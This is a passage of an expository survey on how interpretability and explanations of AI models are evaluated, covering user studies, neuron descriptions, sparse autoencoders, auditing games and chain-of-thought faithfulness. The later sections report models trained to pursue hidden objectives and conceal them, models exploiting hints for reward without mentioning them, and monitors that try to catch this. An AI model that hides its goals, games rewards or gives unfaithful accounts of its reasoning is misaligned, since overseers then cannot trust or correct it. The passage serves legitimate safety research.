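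The experiments used one kind of model, one task and members of the public. Users of the two-input model could also see six facts that the model did not use, which may have made them trust it less. Visible weights did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The researchers had time to study the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

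### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Many explanations include the model output they are meant to explain. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear model. It shows which words or facts mattered most, along with the predicted output. Someone asked to predict the model's output can therefore copy it from the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that prevent this. In the forward test, people study 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predict its outputs on new inputs. They then see the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, people see an input and the model's output, and predict the output for an edited version of the input. They then see an explanation of the original output and predict again.

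People could also do well by working out the correct answer themselves and assuming the model would give the same one. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure the edit changed the model's output half the time.

The study tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, using models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Besides LIME, it tested four kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same, such as the presence of a certain word. Prototype points to a similar example. Decision boundary shows a small set of edits that changes the output. Composite combines these three with LIME. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after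 they saw the explanations. It groups the same responses first by subject (reviews or incomes) and then by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

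Only LIME's change on incomes and Prototype's change on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no explanation worked, so the evidence for either method is weak. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects, since most estimates could be wrong by nine or ten points in either direction.

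Two cases show how an explanation can help or fail. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME identified "funny" and "moment" as the reasons. The edited review kept both words, and the model still rated it positive. Three of six people predicted this before seeing a LIME or Prototype explanation, and five of six did so afterwards. For a review of "a bittersweet film", Anchor's rule was the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help people predict the new rating.

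The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated, though they didn't clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better after seeing explanations they rated highly. A developer who only asks users whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it helps them. The user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both what participants said about relying on a system and how often they used its predictions.

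### Understanding as a set of abilities

If people can predict what a model will do without being able to correct it, researchers could specify which ability they want people to have instead of looking for a single measure of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes six groups of abilities and illustrates them with a system that ranks job applicants.

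| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager sees that the system has ranked April tenth. |
| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was discriminatory. |
| Predicting | A careers consultant expects the system to rank April highly, and tells her to apply. |
| Intervening | April changes her application to improve her rank, or a developer makes the system fairer. |
| Explaining | The manager tells April which qualifications led to her rank. |
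| Designing | A developer specifies the parts of a system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness. |

The later abilities tend to be harder, but a person can have a harder one without an easier one. Nobody needs all six. For example, an auditor checking for discrimination needs to assess the system's past decisions and predict whether it will behave fairly in the future, but doesn't need to be able to build it.

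One objection is that someone might repeat an explanation without understanding it, or predict a model's output by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that neither counts as having the ability, and suggest asking people to put the explanation in their own words or to predict many altered cases. Turing's oral examiner did much the same. These changes improve the tests, but their reply also implies that a person can give the right answer without having the ability being tested. They accept that their tests are only fallible proxies on a more demanding view of understanding, but offer the tests as a useful working definition for research.

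The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the concept of interpretability is worth keeping. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical property captures it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating interpretability as the problem obscures other ways to achieve them. Even a complete account of how a network produced an answer might not justify the answer. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares this to someone who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. But Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

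The study of the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for medical need supports Krishnan's argument. Obermeyer and colleagues found the algorithm's racial bias by comparing its scores with patients' records. They needed to know what the algorithm was predicting, but not how it combined its inputs.

The pneumonia model is a harder case for Krishnan's view. Its prediction about asthma matched the hospital's records, so testing its accuracy on them would not have revealed the problem. Someone who saw the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma could have spotted the danger. Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued that explanations are needed for this kind of problem, where nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Krishnan's advice works best when people can state their goal precisely enough to measure it directly.

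Speith and colleagues add that people sometimes need to know that a goal has been met. A hiring system may treat April, a job applicant, fairly, but she still has reason to ask how it reached its decision.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of weights. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people read a yes/no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. The first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People made each prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it. The study used 50 questions, each with seven variations, and explanations from GPT-4.

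The explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models standing in for people. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Step-by-step reasoning helped these models no more than a justification written after the answer.

These results are more encouraging than Hase and Bansal's, but an explanation may help readers predict the model's answers either by revealing something about the model or by teaching them a fact, such as how fast a cheetah runs. Readers who learn the fact can answer the second question correctly, and will predict the model well whenever it is also correct. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer and not to give their own, but participants could still benefit from facts they learned from the explanation.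 Hase and Bansal guarded against this by including equal numbers of right and wrong model answers.

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge explanations because studies with people are slow and expensive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that more fluent explanations did not necessarily help such a judge predict a model's behavior. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these judges can make predictions without using the explanation, so a good prediction may be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

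In ordinary use, people more often need to know whether an answer is right than what the model would say next. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition-level maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the justification and 80.9 per cent with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there was no sign that they helped these students.

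Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which even explanations that added no information could make people more confident in wrong answers. Better models may make this worse. In Zhu and colleagues' larger tests, which used language models as judges, the most accurate models' justifications tended to be among the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training a model on human preferences also made some errors harder to catch. Among wrong answers to primary-school maths problems that the judges had accepted when they saw the answer alone, the model's justifications led the judges to catch 72 per cent before this training but only 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing.

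The judges did better when the justification drew on the model's other attempts at the same maths problem, or on an outside fact-check, because these gave them information the original justification lacked. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence or doubt didn't help.

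## Interpretability judged by scoring explanations of a model's parts

Someone who uses a model may need only an explanation of a single answer, but researchers who study its internal mechanisms also want to know what its parts do. A large model has too many parts for people to examine one at a time, so in 2023 a team at OpenAI had a language model describe the parts of another model and then scored the descriptions automatically.

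### One model explains another

The parts were neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. For each word a language model reads, a neuron produces a number called its activation, which is higher when the neuron is more active. (Strictly, models read tokens, which may be only part of a word.) Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored each neuron in three steps:

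1. GPT-4 saw passages of text with the neuron's activation beside each word, and wrote a short description of what made the neuron active.
2. GPT-4 then saw a passage and the description, without the activations, and predicted the activation for each word.
3. The researchers compared the predicted activations with the real ones. The correlation between them was the score.

This applies simulatability to a single neuron, with a language model in place of the person. The table shows an invented example with the description "days of the week".

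| | We | met | on | Monday | for | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The description scores very well, with a correlation of 0.99, but the score depends on which passages are in the sample. Suppose the neuron responds to "Monday" and to no other day. If the sample also includes "Call me Friday", the prediction for "Friday" is 8 and the real activation is 0, and the correlation over all nine words drops to 0.65.

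Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. A low score can mean that no short description would fit the neuron, or that GPT-4 described it badly, since people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

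### High scores and what they miss

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) gave a reason to distrust even a convincing description of a neuron, because what the neuron seems to respond to can change with the dataset. The paper examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. In novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

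Many other neurons behaved the same way. The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. For random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, they found patterns in 27 of 33 sets. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

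A clear pattern in one collection of text is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron represents. The researchers' remedy was to test each description on several collections. Bills and colleagues took their passages from GPT-2's training text, which is more varied than a set of Quora questions. But OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

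Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2's neurons more thoroughly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (about 0.6 per cent of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected sentences that fitted the description and sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active in only 64 per cent of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the sentences in which the neurons were active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

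The original score can miss such errors because it uses only ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones, and few random passages mention Thursday. Many descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's answers. In their example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and researchers replace the activations of some neurons with those recorded for the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual experiments included naming capital cities and choosing verb tenses. Picking neurons by GPT-4's descriptions mostly worked no better than picking them at random, while picking neurons whose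 activations tracked the relevant words worked far better.

Someone who wants to edit a model therefore can't rely on these descriptions to find the right neurons. The descriptions might still be accurate about when a neuron is active, which is all OpenAI had claimed for them. For instance, a neuron that responds to full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and its description would be the same either way. The model may also spread a concept over so many neurons that changing a few has little effect.

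### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a simple extra network trained to recover these patterns, which researchers call features. Researchers used one to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

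The autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, *x*, and rewrites them as a sum of patterns *d*, each multiplied by a strength *z*:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The strengths are never negative. In the standard version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of *x*. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active for any word, and λ sets the balance between the two. For a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, a typical autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features, of which perhaps 160 are active at once.

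Researchers score these features much as Bills and colleagues scored neurons, but more cheaply. A language model reads a feature's description and picks out the passages or words that should activate the feature, instead of predicting every activation. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

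Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with up to about 7 billion adjustable numbers and replaced those numbers with random ones, which left networks that had learned nothing and couldn't produce sensible text. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks and scored 100 features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the original and random networks overlapped.

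The score does measure something, because it fell almost to the level of guessing in another control, where the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. In most of the random networks a word keeps the same code, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. Features from the trained networks, unlike those from the random networks, became less tied to single words in later layers, but the automated score does not take this difference into account.

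A high average score is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. The descriptions may still be accurate, because a random network may respond to single words and the autoencoder may capture this correctly. The control's results also vary between networks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models Heap and colleagues tested, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

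A second team, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They either fixed those parts at random values or let them move only a limited distance from random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing facts in a model. The rest of each autoencoder could still learn, so the versions weren't entirely random. But we would expect a bigger gap if the fully trained autoencoders had discovered the model's own concepts.

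Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a network's activity quite well from largely the wrong parts.

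### Testing what features are good for

Researchers who doubted these measures began to ask what people could do with the features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. One tests whether someone can use the features to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still gives French as the local language. Another checks whether features have gaps, as when a feature responds to most words starting with S but misses some for no clear reason. Autoencoders that did better on the usual measures often did no better on the practical ones. One design rebuilt activations slightly less well than other designs but was much better at separating concepts.

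*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each model and layer tested. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The second was to steer a model, which means making it bring the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was an average of the three that falls to zero if any of them is zero.

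| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a way of training a model further with little compute. In difference in means, a simpler method, researchers average the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the result as a direction. Difference in means and plain word counts both detected concepts far better than autoencoder features chosen by their automatically generated descriptions.

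The last two rows suggest that poor descriptions were part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not, so a feature that is good for recognising a concept may not be good for producing it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the right labels help with steering too. They labelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With labels from several of the sites, features steered a Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, and the concepts were simpler, so prompting also did better than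 it had in AxBench. Even so, some features that seemed useless in AxBench may work but have had the wrong label. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and see it as more useful for research than for products.

The most influential negative result came from Google DeepMind in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious safety work, they should already make something possible that other methods did not. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, was almost perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks.

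This and other disappointments led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had similar trouble finding tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). Autoencoders often looked promising in their early results, until they found a stronger method for comparison. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win".

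Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that detection tasks don't test whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. Marks argued that even with a perfect autoencoder, a classifier built from a few features might not handle unfamiliar cases much better than an ordinary probe. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a probe trained on clean labelled examples is in some sense the ideal tool for this task, and that the model's concept of a harmful request may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would then get a lower score. These are good objections to reading the DeepMind result as proof that the features are wrong, but they aren't reasons to use the features for detecting harmful requests.

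Smith and colleagues did find one use for autoencoders. The features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless requests in their data also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which nobody had thought to label beforehand. A classifier could have learned to detect this formatting instead of harmfulness. Autoencoders may be better suited to finding patterns that nobody is looking for, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could spot accidental patterns too.

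### Auditing games

An auditing game tests this ability directly by having one team plant a secret in a model and others try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents that described reward models as giving higher scores to certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model learned to produce these features and to conceal the reason. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data.

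Marks later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, had turned out to be a good alternative to autoencoders. But outside investigators often can't see the training data. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the game with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. Several ways of questioning the model failed to reveal its objective, but one autoencoder feature became active whenever the model exploited a flaw. In the original Llama, the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. Nobody knows whether a team that didn't already know the objective would have noticed the feature or worked out what it meant.

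A single planted secret can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model. As a group, the tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped a little when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all when it had learned from examples.

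Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It neglected the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't use it to make a guess. A low success rate may therefore reflect the agent as much as the tool. The agent here was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might get more out of the same features. People in the apartment-price experiments also sometimes made poor use of accurate information about a model.

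### Whether usefulness defines interpretability

A method can be useful without making a model more interpretable. Prompting steered the models best in AxBench, but a prompt doesn't explain how a model works. Marks similarly argues that researchers who use a linear probe only as a classifier, without examining the direction it has found, aren't interpreting anything. A method's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. If someone writes better prompts, autoencoders will look less useful, even though their features will be just as accurate.

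Usefulness works better as evidence that an explanation is true, and the evidence is strongest when people couldn't do the task without the explanation. Marks gives the example of a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, partly by using their gender. Researchers read descriptions of its features and switched off the ones about gender. They had no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, so they had to rely on what the features meant. But somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than it looked, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

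Smith and colleagues are willing to judge tools by their usefulness rather than by whether they find a model's true concepts, which they suspect may not exist. They think an approximation could be good enough to debug a model or find out whether it is deceiving people. Krishnan, who doubted that the concept of interpretability was worth keeping, would presumably agree. Judging tools by usefulness is a sensible way for a company to decide which ones to develop. It works less well when the company wants assurance that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody can count the objectives a tool has missed. Success in AuditBench varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and a real hidden objective might arise in some other way. To judge whether a tool would find such an objective, people need to know why it found the planted behaviours.

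## Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought (CoT). People can look for hidden objectives in this text without examining the model's internal activity. The model can use earlier steps in later ones, but many researchers also treat the text as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, including 16 of the 42 medical papers, regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable.

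An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a correct method, but researchers traced its answer to a different one, so the explanation was unfaithful.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

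In "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. They would need to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the explanations that look better and catch more of the model's errors, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

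Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. They asked for measures of how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### The hint test

Researchers rarely know the real reason for a model's answer. In the hint test they supply one themselves:

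1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. They keep only the cases where the model changes its answer to the hinted one.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, then answers them again with hints. It switches to the hinted answer 30 times and mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, so its faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40 per cent. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose this one also switched ten times to an option that was neither its original answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so that is about five switches for each. About five of the 30 switches to the hinted answer would then probably have happened without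 the hint, and the corrected rate is 12/25, or 48 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. A forum critique, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes how they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six types of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also studied training that led models to exploit hints for reward, and those models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

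### Twelve models and two ways of scoring

Young gave similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers, to 12 models that anyone can download. The models switched to those answers 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. The share that did ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation.

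Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search and sent those without a match to a panel of three other language models. The table leaves out the sixth type of hint, which rearranged the options and added no text.

| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
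| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The scoring method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when scored by keywords and panel, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh when Claude was the judge, with 68.3 per cent. The two methods measure the same construct, but their results differ too much to justify quoting a single faithfulness rate for a model.

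Comparisons between studies are also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's later one. Young suggests that the later test had more explicit hints and a more generous judge, and that the model may have changed between the two.

The keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

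### Mentioning a hint and depending on the reasoning

An explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the reasoning it does give may still have contributed to the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with reasoning that played no part in the answer. When they ran the test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed in every condition. They then tested whether the answers depended on the chains of thought that had failed.

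In one of these tests, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

Tests of dependence can give a capable model a low faithfulness score even if its stated reasoning was accurate. The model may not need written reasoning for an easy question, so its answer stays the same when researchers remove the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, on a test Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023, a 13-billion-parameter model appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger models.

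Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space, the chance that it mentions the hint at least once should rise with more attempts. With the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90 per cent for Gemma-3-4b after 16 attempts but stayed below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for any model when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

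At least one mention of the hint in 16 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model mentions the hint in any one attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which reaches 90 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent. At that rate, someone who reads a single chain of thought would find no mention of the hint about 87 per cent of the time, whatever the reason for the omission.

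### Tasks that need written reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the research group METR, questions whether anyone needs complete faithfulness. It treats the chain of thought as a tool that models use for hard problems. A model can take a professor's opinion into account without writing anything down, but it will probably have to write out some of the steps in a long plan, and a reader can then see them.

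In an earlier Anthropic version of the hint test, the hints gave the right answers to questions the model had got wrong. METR first corrected a flaw in this design, which was that a model can get a question right on a second try without using the hint. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice with no hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some of the apparently unfaithful answers in the original test may therefore not have depended on the hint. METR switched to maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times it tried them.

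METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle. METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model almost never solved it when told to answer immediately.

The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. Under a strict definition, the model had to acknowledge that it was using a clue, and models often failed to do so even when the clue was hard. Under a relaxed definition, the model only had to show every major step in working out the clue. If the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a model could pass by showing that it multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. Of 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition, and it wasn't sure about those.

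METR had chosen clues that models couldn't use without writing something down, so the chains of thought unsurprisingly contained traces of them. It is more informative that people and other models could read those traces. METR accepts that this tells us little about simple behaviour. For example, a model might favour some job applicants over others without writing anything about it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found systematic biases that models didn't mention, even when answering ordinary questions with no planted hints.

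METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought without seeing the clues and decide whether each answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the answers that did and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did about as well on easy clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. But the runs with clues used harder problems and an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, so detection may have been easier than it would be in practice. And if only one answer in 1,000 came from a clue, a detector this accurate would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case.

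### How much an observer can learn

Several newer measures assess how much someone can learn from a chain of thought, without judging whether it is a true account. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain this change by noting that the hint test works only when a hint can sway the model, so it yields less and less evidence as models improve. They define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

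In their test, a model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If *a* is their accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it, the score is

(b − a)/(1 − a),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 70 to 79 per cent would score 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. The 18 models tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

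An explanation can help with such predictions just by teaching the reader a fact, and this possibility was a weakness of Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues checked for it by using explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that the model's own explanations contain something specific to it.

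Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

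Helping people predict a model's answers is still only a proxy for faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Claude's description of carrying the 1 would help anyone predict its answers to other sums, even though Claude used a different method.

Researchers who want to catch bad behaviour use a related idea, monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect some property of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025:

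score = sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and METR's detector would score about 0.96.

Developers have begun to report this score for new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 30 responses to each question with a planted influence, such as a hint, and 30 without it. The developers used some of the responses to choose questions where the influence affected the responses, and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have favoured questions where the influence looked strong by chance.

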